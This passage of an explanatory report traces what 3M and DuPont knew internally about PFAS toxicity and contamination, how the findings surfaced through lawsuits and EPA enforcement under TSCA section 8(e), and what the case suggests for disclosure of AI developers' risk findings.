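# What Companies Knew About PFAS Harms, How It Came Out, and What Would Surface AI Developers' Risk Findings Sooner

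## PFAS, their makers and the legal terms needed

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS, are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s to make products resist water, grease, stains and heat. They barely break down in the environment or in the body. Two American companies are central to their history. 3M made the best-studied PFAS, and DuPont used one of them to make Teflon. Both companies had evidence that the chemicals were toxic and were building up in people decades before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the public had it, and outsiders learned much of what they now know about that evidence through lawsuits. Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem, because the companies that build the most capable models are also the first to test them.

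### The chemicals

All PFAS contain carbon bound to fluorine. Minnesota's legal definition, which the state bar association's journal, Bench & Bar of Minnesota (2024), reproduces, requires only one fully fluorinated carbon atom and covers more than 5,000 substances. The federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) attributes their persistence to the strength of the carbon-fluorine bond, which sunlight, water and microbes barely break, according to its *Relevance to Public Health*. The compounds also move easily through soil into groundwater, so waste that a factory buries can contaminate wells.

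Two PFAS matter most here. DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA, which its lawyers and the courts usually call C8) as a processing aid needed to make Teflon, which is a different substance. Perfluorooctane sulfonic acid (PFOS) was tied to Scotchgard, 3M's stain repellent, and to firefighting foam.

A chemical that persists in the environment builds up in people only if their bodies are slow to get rid of it, and they are very slow to get rid of PFOA and PFOS. In the human studies that ATSDR collected, estimates of the half-life, the time the body takes to shed half of what it holds, range from 2.1 to 10.1 years for PFOA and from 3.3 to 27 years for PFOS. The amount in someone who absorbs the same dose every day rises until daily loss equals daily intake. The body then holds the intake over one half-life divided by 0.69, which is nearly six years' worth of PFOA if the half-life is four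 years. A female rat sheds half its PFOA in 2 to 16 hours, so it never holds more than about a day's worth.

This means animal studies can either understate or overstate the risk to people. The same daily dose would produce a higher blood level in a person than in a rat. But most of the harm in animals appeared at blood levels well above those of workers or the public, and rats and mice are more sensitive than humans to one of the mechanisms involved. A company with a worrying rat study had a real warning, but also some genuine uncertainty about what it meant for people.

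That uncertainty has narrowed since, mostly for PFOA. IARC (2025), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classes PFOA as carcinogenic to humans, its top category, and PFOS as possibly carcinogenic. It based the PFOA classification on animal experiments and on how the chemical acts in exposed people's bodies; it still considers the direct human evidence, for testicular and kidney cancer, limited. EPA's *Our Current Understanding of the Human Health and Environmental Risks of PFAS* lists other suspected effects, including high blood pressure in pregnancy, low birth weight, a weaker response to vaccines and raised cholesterol. The EPA says only that exposure may lead to these effects, and notes that most studies cover only a few of the thousands of PFAS.

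### 3M, DuPont and the people who drank the water

According to Bench & Bar of Minnesota, the Minnesota company 3M discovered PFOA in 1945 and PFOS in 1953, and made PFAS mostly at its Cottage Grove plant. It used them in its own products and sold PFOA to DuPont. Lori Swanson sued 3M over polluted groundwater in 2010, when she was Minnesota's attorney general. In *Testimony of Lori Swanson*, given to Congress, Swanson (2019) put 3M's income from these products at almost half a billion dollars a year in 2000, when the company stopped making some of them. Her testimony is one side's account, though she drew it from public court exhibits. 3M settled the case without a trial and has consistently denied that the contamination posed any health risk.

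DuPont's side of the story centres on one factory, the Washington Works, near Parkersburg, West Virginia, on the Ohio River. In the Sixth Circuit's *Travis Abbott v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (2022), a federal appeals court's ruling against DuPont, the judges recount that the company began using PFOA there in the 1950s and released it into the air, the river and landfills without limits until the early 2000s. Its discharges grew between 1984 and 2000. The chemical reached private wells and six public water districts in the surrounding communities, and nearly 80,000 people eventually became part of a single lawsuit because of what they had been drinking. (Chemours, a company that came out of DuPont's reorganisation, took over the plant's discharge permit in 2015.)

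Workers at the plant averaged about 1,000 nanograms of PFOA per millilitre of blood serum in 2001–2004. A group of heavily exposed neighbours who did not work there averaged 423, and the national average was about 5.

Regulators can base limits only on the science available to them, and the level of PFOA they accepted in drinking water fell sharply as more evidence came in. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* lists the levels above which DuPont had to treat or replace its neighbours' water: 150 parts per billion in 2002, 0.5 in 2006, 0.4 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2017. The national limit that the EPA set in 2024 is 0.004 parts per billion, although the agency has proposed letting some water systems take until 2031 to meet it. The 2002 level was 37,500 times today's limit, though the comparison is rough because the numbers differ in legal standing.

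### How an American civil lawsuit runs

A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant allegedly did and what the court should do about it. The allegations are untested at this stage. In federal court the defendant usually has 21 days to answer the complaint or ask the judge to dismiss the case, for instance because the law would offer no remedy even if all the allegations were true.

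If the case survives, discovery follows. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses must answer lawyers' questions under oath in sessions called depositions. If a company has kept its research to itself, this is often the first time its opponents see it. The public does not see the material at this stage. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, says in its guide for journalists that reporters have no right to attend depositions and that evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record. A document usually becomes public when a party files it with the court or a lawyer presents it to a jury.

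A judge can block even that route. A protective order restricts what the parties may do with documents they get from each other, and a sealing order keeps papers in the court file from the public. Companies ask for these orders to guard trade secrets and personal data, which are fair reasons, but the same orders can also keep a safety finding secret.

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold from the other side confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. It does not protect the facts in those communications. A company can withhold an email asking its lawyer how a toxicity result affects its legal position, but it cannot hide the result itself by emailing it to the lawyer. This limit is hard to enforce in practice, because the people requesting the documents cannot read the ones in dispute.

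After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where nobody disputes the relevant facts. Most cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement. Minnesota's suit against 3M settled on the morning the trial was due to start, after seven years and 27 million pages of documents. A settlement normally contains no admission of fault, and the parties may keep its terms private. If a case reaches a jury, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, as U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains, which is a much lower bar than in a criminal trial. A complaint, a settlement and a verdict therefore give very different grounds for believing that a company did what the plaintiff alleges.

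Plaintiffs who blame a chemical for an illness must prove both general causation, meaning that the chemical can cause the disease, and specific causation, meaning that it caused the disease in the person who became ill. Travis Abbott's case is an example of how long such a lawsuit can take. Abbott had lived with contaminated water from the age of six and twice had testicular cancer. He and his wife sued DuPont in November 2017 and went to trial in January 2020. The Sixth Circuit upheld their verdict in December 2022, with one judge dissenting in part.

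Courts usually group claims over injuries on this scale. In a class action, a judge allows a few plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everybody in the same position, and the result generally binds the whole group. The 80,000 water drinkers shared one case this way. Multidistrict litigation keeps each person's suit separate but moves them all to one judge for the stages before trial. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2019), the group of federal judges that decides on such transfers, lists avoiding duplicate discovery as one purpose of the transfers. About 3,500 people with illnesses that scientists had linked to PFOA sued DuPont, and at the company's request the panel sent their cases to a court in Ohio. Lawyers for each side chose three cases for early trials to see how juries would react. After such a transfer, one judge's protective order can govern which documents stay secret in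 thousands of cases.

Most damages compensate the plaintiff for a loss. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant and deter others. In injury suits under state law, plaintiffs can seek them under common law, the law that judges develop case by case, as DuPont's neighbours in West Virginia did. The federal courts' guide for journalists describes punitive damages as generally available only where a statute authorises them, which is too narrow for such suits. Because punitive damages are for knowing or reckless conduct, a claim for them makes what the company knew about the chemical a central issue in the case.

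### What it means for a company to know something

A company has no mind of its own, so "3M knew" can describe at least three different situations.

In some cases, a single employee holds the information. Richard Purdy, an environmental specialist at 3M, assessed the risks of PFOS and put the probability of harm to sea mammals at more than 100 percent. A probability can't exceed 100 percent, so he was presumably expressing how far exposure exceeded a harmful level. He thought the danger was clear and resigned over it in 1999.

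A company knows something more firmly once a department or committee has recorded and reported it. Purdy took his assessment to 3M's internal committee for section 8(e), the provision of the Toxic Substances Control Act that requires companies to tell the EPA at once about substantial risks. By his account, the committee wanted to reconsider once it had a validated figure for PFOS in fishmeal, but the analysis still had not been done three months later. This makes it hard to say whether 3M knew at that point. Asking for a validated measurement is normal scientific caution, but Purdy complained that management never gave the work real priority. If he was right, asking for validation was in effect a way of not finding out.

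A company's knowledge is hardest to deny when its managers have made a decision about it. Swanson testified that in 1998 a committee of 3M scientists recommended telling the EPA that the company's chemicals were widespread in human blood, and that an executive overruled them. If her account is accurate, the executive had the information and decided against reporting it then.

American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so the knowledge of one well-placed employee can be enough. Many states require more before they allow a company to be punished, such as proof that a manager took part in the conduct or approved it.

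Courts and statutes also often add "should have known", which removes the need to prove that anybody knew. In the first PFOA case to reach a jury in Ohio, that of Carla Bartlett, who had kidney cancer, DuPont argued that it had not known her water was contaminated and that the level had stayed within its own internal guidelines. The judge told the jurors to ask whether "a reasonably prudent corporation would have anticipated" that its conduct would likely cause injuries. They found for Bartlett and awarded her $1.6 million. The verdict establishes that DuPont should have foreseen harm, but not what any particular person there believed.

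### From chemicals to AI

In this report, an internal finding is a result, incident or assessment about a product's risk that is known to the company but not to outsiders. The surfacing lag is the time between when the company obtains the finding and when a regulator or the public learns of it. For PFAS, the lag was decades long. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are like 3M in one respect. They study the product first, with access nobody else has, and outsiders see the results late or not at all.

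The comparison has limits. AI developers warn the public about the dangers of their own products, though they can give a general warning while a specific result remains unpublished. Their findings are also often test results about what a model might do, whereas 3M and DuPont had measurements of a chemical in people's blood. And AI products change within months, while PFOA stayed the same molecule for as long as DuPont used it, so a finding that comes out even a year late may concern a model that has already been replaced.

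## What 3M and DuPont found, and how long it stayed inside

DuPont had evidence in 1961 that chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged the livers of rats. In 1975, 3M's chemists matched one of the company's compounds to a contaminant in blood-bank samples from ordinary Americans. Outsiders can date these findings mainly because opposing lawyers obtained the companies' internal papers. The DuPont record comes largely from 39 documents that Robert Bilott, a lawyer for neighbours of a DuPont plant, gathered through discovery. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) analyses those documents. The 3M record comes from exhibits in Minnesota's lawsuit, which Swanson attached to her testimony. Most of what the public has seen was therefore written by company staff but selected by the companies' opponents.

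### Animal studies, 1961 to 1979

In 1961 Dorothy Hood, a chief of toxicology at DuPont, tested Teflon's dispersing agents on rats. The most sensitive sign of harm was an enlarged liver, which appeared at low doses. She advised staff to handle the materials "with extreme care" and to keep them off their skin. Gaber and colleagues list the agents as C6, C9 and one called ART. C6 and C9 are close relatives of C8, so Hood's result was a warning about the chemical family, though she did not test C8 itself.

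By 1970, DuPont's toxicology laboratory, Haskell, had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested", according to an internal request by W.E. Hilton, who worked at the Washington Works. Such phrases normally describe acute toxicity, the harm from a single large dose, so they are weak evidence about the effects of small doses over decades. In 1979 Haskell reported that two dogs had died two days after a single dose of 450 milligrams. The same report described enlarged livers in rats given low doses, which was more relevant to the workers.

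Monkeys fared worse. In a 90-day study in 1978, PFOA caused lesions in the bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes, which are parts of the immune system. Researchers cut short a parallel study of PFOS because monkeys died at every dose. Industry sponsored both studies, according to *Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health*, and a short review article mentioned the monkey research in 1980.

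### The blood-bank samples of 1975

The most consequential 3M finding began outside the company. William Guy, of the University of Florida, and his colleague Donald Taves had found organic fluorine (fluorine bound to carbon) in blood plasma from five cities in New York and Texas. Natural fluoride levels in the water varied widely among the cities, but organic fluorine levels in the blood did not differ measurably by region, so the water was an unlikely source. The compound turned up in 98 of 100 people. Another colleague analysed it by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies a molecule from the signals its atoms give off in a magnetic field, and thought it was an acid with seven or eight carbon atoms, like PFOA.

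On 14 August 1975 Guy phoned 3M to ask whether Scotchgard or anything else in general use contained such chemicals. "We plead ignorance", G.H. Crawford of 3M wrote in his record of the call, adding that he had told Guy Scotchgard was a polymer, not an acid. Crawford thought the least unlikely source was residue from a chemical that 3M sold to DuPont for making Teflon. He called even this "pretty far-fetched" and noted that nobody had suggested it to Guy. He also proposed putting 3M's NMR specialist in touch with Guy's.

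J.D. LaZerte, also of 3M, recorded another call from Guy on 22 August. LaZerte confirmed that 3M made PFOA, but declined to identify the company's other products, which he called proprietary, and warned Guy against speculating. Swanson told Congress that 3M misled the two scientists. The memos support her in that 3M withheld information, though LaZerte did answer the direct question about PFOA truthfully.

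According to 3M's own chronology, the company sent a chemist to the conference where Guy and Taves presented their work, and he came back with a copy of the NMR spectrum. The laboratory compared it with the spectra of ten 3M compounds and had matched it to PFOS by 6 November 1975. In December three 3M employees visited Guy and Taves and agreed that the company would try to isolate the compound. When one of the three phoned Taves the following September to report progress, he described 3M's test method and its fluorine readings from Red Cross plasma. The chronology does not list the PFOS match among the things he told Taves.

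Guy and Taves continued to attribute the fluorine to PFOA. A later 3M timeline includes a recollection by Richard Newmark, the company's NMR specialist, that its lawyers urged the laboratory in 1979 not to release the compound's true identity. Swanson presented this advice as fact, but the source is a second-hand note of one employee's memory. The evidence for the match itself is much stronger, because 3M recorded it at the time.

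Anyone who attended the 1975 conference could learn that most people sampled had a fluorine compound in their blood. 3M's secret was which compound it most resembled, and that information would have pointed other scientists to PFOS and 3M.

### Workers' blood, livers and pregnancies

3M also tested its own staff, and in April 1976 it found up to 100 times the normal level of organic fluorine in the blood of laboratory workers who handled fluorochemicals. By June it had found up to 1,000 times the normal level in workers at its Minnesota plant. Medical examinations there ended in January 1977 and found no abnormality that 3M attributed to the chemicals. 3M's medical director published the blood results in 1980 and reported "no ill health effects attributable to the exposure".

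In 1978, DuPont physician Y.L. Power reviewed the records of 31 exposed employees and found borderline raised liver readings in 60 percent of them. He wrote that this disturbed him, but he did not consider the readings clinically significant and thought the group too small to prove anything. He then compared staff who worked near Teflon production with unexposed colleagues and found raised liver enzymes, a common sign of liver stress, nearly four times as often in the exposed group.

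The companies' evidence on C8 and pregnancy came partly from rats and partly from their own employees. In 1981 scientists confirmed that C8 had caused eye changes in the foetuses of exposed rats. DuPont moved women out of jobs with exposure that year. Meanwhile, in a survey of eight pregnancies among its exposed employees, two of the babies had defects, one of the eyes and nose and the other of the eyes and tear ducts.

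A one-page sheet of blood results recorded C8 in all eight women. One mother's blood contained 0.078 parts per million, and her baby's umbilical cord blood contained 0.055, about 70 percent as much. The baby was healthy. The EPA later called the sheet the first direct human evidence that PFOA (C8) crosses the placenta.

Eight births are too few to show that C8 caused a defect, although the defects affected the same organ as in the rats. The cord blood was better evidence, but only of exposure. In the case the EPA brought over the sheet in 2004, the two sides disputed even the value of the cord blood evidence. DuPont's expert, Jonathan Borak, argued that any competent toxicologist would have expected PFOA to cross the placenta, and that one measurement could not show how fast it did so. DuPont also pointed out that it had already given the EPA similar data from animals. The EPA's expert, David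 Gray, replied that toxicologists would not expect a large, electrically charged molecule to cross so readily. The judge, Barbara Gunning, ruled in 2005 that the disagreement needed a hearing, and the parties then settled.

3M later cited animal evidence that was more favourable to the companies. Its 1997 safety sheet reported no birth defects in rats or rabbits.

### The neighbours' tap water

DuPont had found C8 in water near the Washington Works by 1984. It set its guideline for communities, one part per billion, in June 1991, and maintains that the figure was provisional until February 1992. The company therefore could not have understood in 1987, as the EPA says it did, that water in nearby homes exceeded that guideline.

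By the autumn of 1991, though, the company had both numbers. Its records showed 0.7 to 3.9 parts per billion of C8 in home tap water, with the highest reading from that August. A new well 2.7 miles from the plant had 2.4 parts per billion. DuPont concluded that it had no duty to tell the EPA. It later argued that 3.9 parts per billion posed no risk, and cited a panel including EPA scientists that had accepted 150. The limit the EPA set in 2024 is nearly a thousand times lower than the highest 1991 reading.

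DuPont also says it had already told the agency. In February 1990 it sent the EPA a plan for investigating contamination at the site that mentioned C8 in wells serving the town of Lubeck. The EPA's lawyers answered that the agency had rejected the plan as deficient and the version DuPont resubmitted in December no longer mentioned the wells. Lubeck's water utility told its customers about the C8 in 2000 and passed on DuPont's assurance that the company's own guidelines protected their health.

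### Tumours

In 1990 a DuPont laboratory linked C8 to benign testicular tumours in rats. In 1994 a DuPont report noted a "possible increase in prostate cancers" at a 3M plant that made C8, and recommended evaluating less toxic replacements. A 3M safety sheet from 1997 warned that a product contained "a chemical which can cause cancer", citing joint 3M-DuPont studies from 1983 and 1993. 3M removed the warning the same year, according to Swanson.

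Journals had reported tumours in exposed animals from the 1980s, so some of the evidence was public. In 2003 DuPont gave the EPA a study of its workers that found significantly raised death rates from bladder and kidney cancer, but it did not publish the study elsewhere.

### The surfacing lag, finding by finding

The table counts a finding as public from the earliest date when outsiders could learn the same fact from any source. If a journal reported an effect that DuPont had seen in private, the lag ends when the journal published it, even if DuPont's own report stayed secret much longer. "At the latest" means that the EPA could have read the published work by then but may have known sooner.

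| Finding | Known inside | EPA learned | Public learned | Channel | Lag in years (EPA / public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged livers in rats (DuPont) | 1961 | 1980s at the latest | 1980s | Journals reported the same effect | up to 28 / 19–28 |
| C8 "highly toxic when inhaled" (DuPont) | 1970 | Not established | 1998 at the earliest, for the memo itself | Discovery | unknown / at least 28 |
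| Blood-bank compound matched to PFOS (3M) | 1975 | About 1998 | 2000 | 3M's contacts with the EPA, then its announcement that it would stop making some PFAS | about 23 / 25 |
| Workers' blood far above normal (3M) | 1976 | 1980 at the latest | 1980 | Article by 3M's medical director | up to 4 / 4 |
| Deaths and immune-tissue damage in monkeys (industry-sponsored) | 1978 | 1980 at the latest, in outline | 1980, in outline | Review article | up to 2 / 2 |
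| Raised liver enzymes in workers (DuPont) | 1978 | 1996 at the latest | 1996 | 3M-funded study of exposed men with a similar result | up to 18 / 18 |
| PFOA in cord blood, defects in two of eight babies (DuPont) | 1981 | 2001 | 2004 at the latest | Discovery, Bilott's letter to the EPA, then the EPA's complaint | 20 / up to 23 |
| C8 in home tap water (DuPont) | 1987 | 2001 (1990, by DuPont's account) | 2000 | Water utility told customers; Bilott wrote to the EPA | 14 (or 3) / 13 |
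| Testicular tumours in rats (DuPont) | 1990 | Not established | Not established for this study | Journals had reported other animal tumours | cannot be calculated |

The results that came out quickly were ones somebody chose to publish, and 3M's article on its workers reached a reassuring conclusion. Findings that only a company could have made, such as those from its employees' cord blood, stayed inside the company for about two decades. The tap water case is unusual because customers heard about it before the date when the EPA says it found out.

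### How findings stayed inside without an open lie

Much of this could happen without anyone saying anything false. A company can leave a study unpublished, and no general rule requires it to publish in a journal. Lawyers for Minnesota learned that 3M had some evidence by 1993 that goats passed PFAS to their young in milk, and that human mothers probably would too. They found no sign that 3M had published the study or gone on to test human milk.

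3M also avoided producing some results. Eric Reiner, an employee, complained in 1988 that his division had refused to fund proper tests of whether its surfactants, chemicals used in cleaning products and firefighting foam, broke down in the environment. Managers were certain the tests would show that they did not. "The Division couldn't see a benefit of generating this negative data", he wrote. Meanwhile, a German laboratory had used a method that Reiner considered unsuitable for these chemicals and reported that one of the products partly degraded. German officials believed the result, and 3M did not correct them.

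DuPont had two laboratories retest the liver enzymes. The results followed the same trend, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently, and DuPont adopted the more permissive range. This allowed the company to conclude that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a work-related health problem. Widening the range reduces the number of results counted as abnormal, but it does not explain why exposed workers had nearly four times as many abnormal results as the control group under the original range.

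The notices to staff relied on careful wording. A 1980 communication that the two companies shared compared C8's toxicity to that of table salt. Even if the comparison held for a single dose, it left out that the body clears salt quickly and keeps C8 for years. DuPont told employees in April 1981 that it knew of no evidence of birth defects "caused by C-8 at DuPont". The EPA says DuPont had the blood sheet from mid-June, so the notice may have been literally accurate when DuPont issued it. But the word "caused" limited what the notice denied, and DuPont did not later tell employees about the two babies.

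3M and DuPont shared data with each other. They coordinated animal studies, and 3M told DuPont about the possible prostate cancers. Each company therefore understood the risk better than it could have from its own research alone, while workers, neighbours and independent scientists had to rely on what the companies published.

### What the document study can support

To measure the gap between private and public knowledge, Gaber and colleagues read all 39 documents in Bilott's collection, which date from 1961 to 2006, and searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for work on PFAS toxicity from 1940 to 2002. The search returned 595 results, 66 of them from before 1980. They also sorted the documents by six strategies that earlier researchers had found in tobacco and other industries, such as influencing the research question or suppressing unfavourable results.

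Their main result is that industry had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before public findings reported it. They concluded that the two companies relied more on silence than on the tobacco industry's strategy of manufacturing doubt. *Emerging toxicological awareness of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* likewise reports that few toxicology studies were published before 2000 and that internal company documents revealed harm in several animal species.

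The timeline is sound evidence that particular findings existed by particular dates, but a weaker picture of everything the companies knew or did. It rests on a tiny sample of 39 documents. According to UCSF's press release about the study, *Makers of PFAS Chemicals Covered up the Dangers* (2023), Bilott gave the papers to documentary makers, who donated them to the university's archive. A lawyer building a case has little reason to collect reassuring studies. The sample also contains far more about DuPont than about 3M.

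The study counts non-publication as suppression, so that label does not show that anybody decided to hide a result. PubMed also misses conference papers and studies in the EPA's files, so the study understates how much was public. Some of the industry's work did appear in journals, including 3M's 1980 article on its workers' blood. Other records confirm the long delays for the cord blood and the PFOS match, but for these reasons "21 years" should not be read as the average delay for the industry's research.

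### What the companies say the data showed

In the EPA case, DuPont admitted that PFOA builds up in people and that high enough doses damage the liver in some test animals. But it argued that the effect at lower doses comes from peroxisome proliferation, a multiplication of certain structures inside liver cells, and that humans are not susceptible to this process. In 1991 it had recorded its view that, based on the information it had, "no health hazards exist."

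Some published research from the time was reassuring. A 1993 study of workers found no increase in deaths from liver disease, and the 3M-funded study of 1996 found no clinical liver damage, but it did find enzyme abnormalities. Scientists inside 3M were more concerned. One wrote in 1979 that it was "paramount to begin now an assessment" of possible long-term effects, including cancer, because the chemicals stay in the body for so long.

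The companies could reasonably argue that the science was uncertain for the rat livers and the tumours, because people might respond differently from rodents. That argument is much less convincing for the blood-bank match and the tap water results, which showed where the chemical had gone. The companies could have reported those measurements without first deciding whether the chemical was harmful.

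## The duty to report to the regulator, and how it failed

Since January 1977, American law has required chemical companies to tell the EPA at once when they learn that a product may be seriously dangerous. Congress wrote this duty, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), out of concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers such as those of vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, which gave workers a rare liver cancer. Companies have since sent the agency more than 20,000 reports, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. Reformers now want much the same duty for AI developers, so the duty's record with PFAS matters beyond chemicals. DuPont had the cord blood result for nearly twenty years without reporting it, and the EPA got it from a lawyer who was suing the company.

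### Who must report, what and when

The duty falls on anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical as a business. The EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) gives no exemption for small firms, by-products, impurities or chemicals still at the research stage. Testing laboratories and trade unions have no duty unless they also deal in the chemical. Companies also do not have to report what they learn about a chemical after they stop making and selling it, a gap that matters for substances that stay in people's blood for years.

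A company must report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The information does not have to prove the risk, and the EPA expects that it usually won't. The company has to consider how serious the effect is and how likely it is to happen. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure it needs before it must report. For cancer or birth defects, the chemical's presence on the market counts as enough exposure. If people already suspect a chemical of serious harm, finding it somewhere new can be enough to require a report. The company should not carry out a full risk assessment first or weigh the product's economic benefits against the danger.

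By that standard the 1981 cord blood result looks like a strong candidate. DuPont already knew of the eye changes in rat foetuses, and the blood sheet showed the chemical reaching a human one. (The 1991 guide came ten years later, but the EPA's policy statement of 1978 already told companies to consider both the seriousness of an effect and its probability.)

A company does not have to report information if it knows the EPA already has it, for instance because a journal has published it. It also does not have to report a result that only corroborates a well-established effect. But the EPA does not count a result as corroborative if it confirms a serious effect that scientists had only suspected.

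"Immediately" means within 15 working days. The period starts when any employee capable of understanding the information obtains it, and a preliminary result or a remark in a private meeting can start it. The EPA says DuPont had the blood sheet on 15 June 1981, which would put the deadline in early July.

### Why the company decides

The decision to report rests with the company, most obviously because nobody else knows the information exists. The EPA also wanted important findings quickly, without duplicate or ill-considered notices from individual employees. It therefore let companies take "exclusive responsibility" for reporting what their employees found. If the company has a proper internal procedure, an employee meets the legal duty to report by telling the right supervisor. The company must then tell the employee what it decided and, if it decided not to report, that the employee has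 a protected right to go to the EPA directly. The 3M committee to which Richard Purdy took his assessment of PFOS made decisions of this kind.

This may help keep the number of reports manageable, but it leaves the decision to the company, which has the most to lose. If a company doesn't report, the EPA can't tell whether the company found nothing or found something and judged it minor.

The standard was also vague, and DuPont's lawyers pointed out that the EPA could only publish guidance on it, because Congress had given the agency no power to make binding rules under section 8(e). They also cited earlier cases against Union Carbide, Monsanto and Halocarbon Products, each over a single study or piece of information. All three cases ended in settlements in which the EPA and the company recorded that they still disagreed about what the law required.

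By 1991 the EPA had noticed that some companies with worrying results were weighing the bad study against everything else they knew, in a "weight-of-the-evidence" assessment, and then "wrongly discounting" it. Scientists normally weigh evidence this way to decide whether a chemical is harmful, but companies shouldn't use it to decide whether to report a study, because the weighing is the regulator's job and the regulator can't weigh a study it has never seen.

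### The Compliance Audit Program

The EPA responded by offering companies a deal, set out in *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up would search its own files for studies it should have reported, hand them over, and pay a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. The company would decide which studies were reportable, but the EPA kept the right to pursue it over any it wrongly left out.

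In all, 122 companies registered. DuPont's final report, in October 1992, listed 1,380 studies: 24 on human health, 69 that the company had already submitted late, and 1,287 others. The penalty for each of the 69 late studies was $5,000. Without the cap, DuPont would have owed $8,427,000 in total. It paid $1 million, or about $725 a study.

Companies probably did not need to report some of those studies. Judge Barbara Gunning later noted that the cap gave them a reason to report too much. Once a company had reached $1 million, reporting another study cost nothing and protected it from a later penalty.

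This makes it odd that the cord blood sheet was missing. Adding it would have had no downside for DuPont. Perhaps the reviewers never came across the sheet, which was a single undated page, or perhaps they saw it and thought it didn't need to be reported. DuPont's later argument that the sheet was uninformative fits the second explanation better.

The programme worked worst for contamination, the category that mattered most to DuPont's neighbours. On 20 June 1991 the EPA suspended the part of its guidance that covered "widespread and previously unsuspected distribution" of a chemical in the environment, because it feared receiving too many unnecessary reports. It told companies to use reasonable judgement in the meantime and reminded them that their statutory duty to report still applied. Six days later, according to the EPA's lawyers, DuPont began reviewing its data on C8 in the local water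 to decide whether it had to report them.

In September the EPA postponed the audit of environmental data until six months after it had issued new guidance, which it expected to do in the spring of 1992. It issued the guidance in June 2003. In 1996, while the guidance was still pending, the agency signed an agreement with DuPont stating that environmental information from before the new guidance "will not be the subject of" a section 8(e) penalty action. In 2004 it brought a section 8(e) penalty action against the company.

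### The eight counts against DuPont

On 6 March 2001 Bilott sent the EPA copies of company documents from the neighbours' lawsuit. The agency filed its first complaint in July 2004 and a second in December. It added four more counts based on material that DuPont handed over during settlement talks. Seven of the eight counts alleged breaches of section 8(e), and Count 3 concerned a permit under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the federal waste law.

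| Count | What DuPont allegedly failed to report | When DuPont had it | How the EPA got it | Penalty under the EPA's policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PFOA in a baby's umbilical cord blood | June 1981 | Bilott, March 2001 | up to $183,837,500 |
| 2 | PFOA in home tap water | 1991, with some earlier data | Bilott, March 2001 | $1,036,433 |
| 3 | The cord blood result again, in answer to a direct request | Request made May 1997 | Bilott, March 2001 | $312,300 |
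| 4 | PFOA in the blood of 12 neighbours | Summer 2004 | Bilott, September 2004 | $42,250 |
| 5 | PFOA in the blood of 10 other neighbours | 2004, by the EPA's reckoning | DuPont, December 2004 | about $130,000 at most |
| 6–8 | Three studies of rats that inhaled perfluorinated chemicals | July and August 1997 | DuPont, December 2004 or January 2005 | about $4.5 million together |

The penalties, except the one for Count 5, come from the EPA's memorandum justifying the settlement. The EPA gave no total for Count 5, but the table's figure follows from the agency's formula and a delay of less than three months.

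DuPont had already given the EPA animal data from 1982 showing that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats. Count 1 was about the human result, which the EPA valued more because it removed the guesswork of applying animal findings to people. Oscar Hernandez, an EPA scientist, stated in an affidavit that the agency might have worked faster on PFOA if it had received the sheet in 1981. He didn't claim that the EPA would have done anything different with it.

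Confusion over the audit programme complicated Count 2. DuPont read the 1996 agreement as a promise covering all environmental data from before 2003, including its tap water results. The EPA's lawyers replied that the programme covered only data from before 1991, that the ordinary duty to report had continued from then until 1996, and that the 1996 promise applied only to later data. Gunning refused to dismiss the count, but she wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the agreement and that the EPA, which had drafted it, kept changing its interpretation. After that ruling the agency faced the possibility of recovering nothing for the water, and it calculated a penalty only for 1992 to 1996.

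Count 3 is the most revealing of the eight, although the sum was small, because it involved a direct request from the EPA. While overseeing a clean-up investigation at the Washington Works, the agency asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about C8. DuPont sent some but left out the cord blood result. Its lawyers later argued that the company had answered voluntarily, because C8 was not a listed hazardous waste, and that the EPA had not asked for "all" the information. Gunning rejected the argument that the EPA could ask only about listed wastes. She quoted an earlier judge's remark that letting companies decide what was relevant meant trusting "a fox to be completely objective" about the hens. She did not decide whether the blood result counted as toxicological information.

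DuPont's failure to report the twelve neighbours' blood results, the subject of Count 4, is hard to explain, because the EPA had sued it for failing to report blood data less than a month before it received them. According to the EPA, DuPont received the results between 29 July and 5 August 2004. The neighbours' blood contained 15.7 to 128 parts per billion of PFOA, well above the national average. The EPA calculated that the violation lasted only ten days, which is why the penalty was so small. It ended when Bilott sent in the results himself.

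The ten people in Count 5 reportedly drank from private wells near landfills where DuPont had dumped PFOA. DuPont volunteered their results, along with 41 boxes of documents, without conceding that the law required it to. The EPA already had most of these documents, but it picked out the three rat studies that became Counts 6 to 8.

DuPont claimed the identities of the chemicals in those three studies as confidential business information, so the public could learn that the EPA considered the chemicals a substantial risk but not what they were. Section 8(e) allows this. The company sends the EPA a full copy and, for the public file, a copy with the confidential parts removed. The EPA asks for a written justification but does not usually check the public version for mistakes. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported that companies claimed much of their TSCA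 data as confidential and that the EPA could therefore share little of it.

### How $183.8 million became $10.25 million

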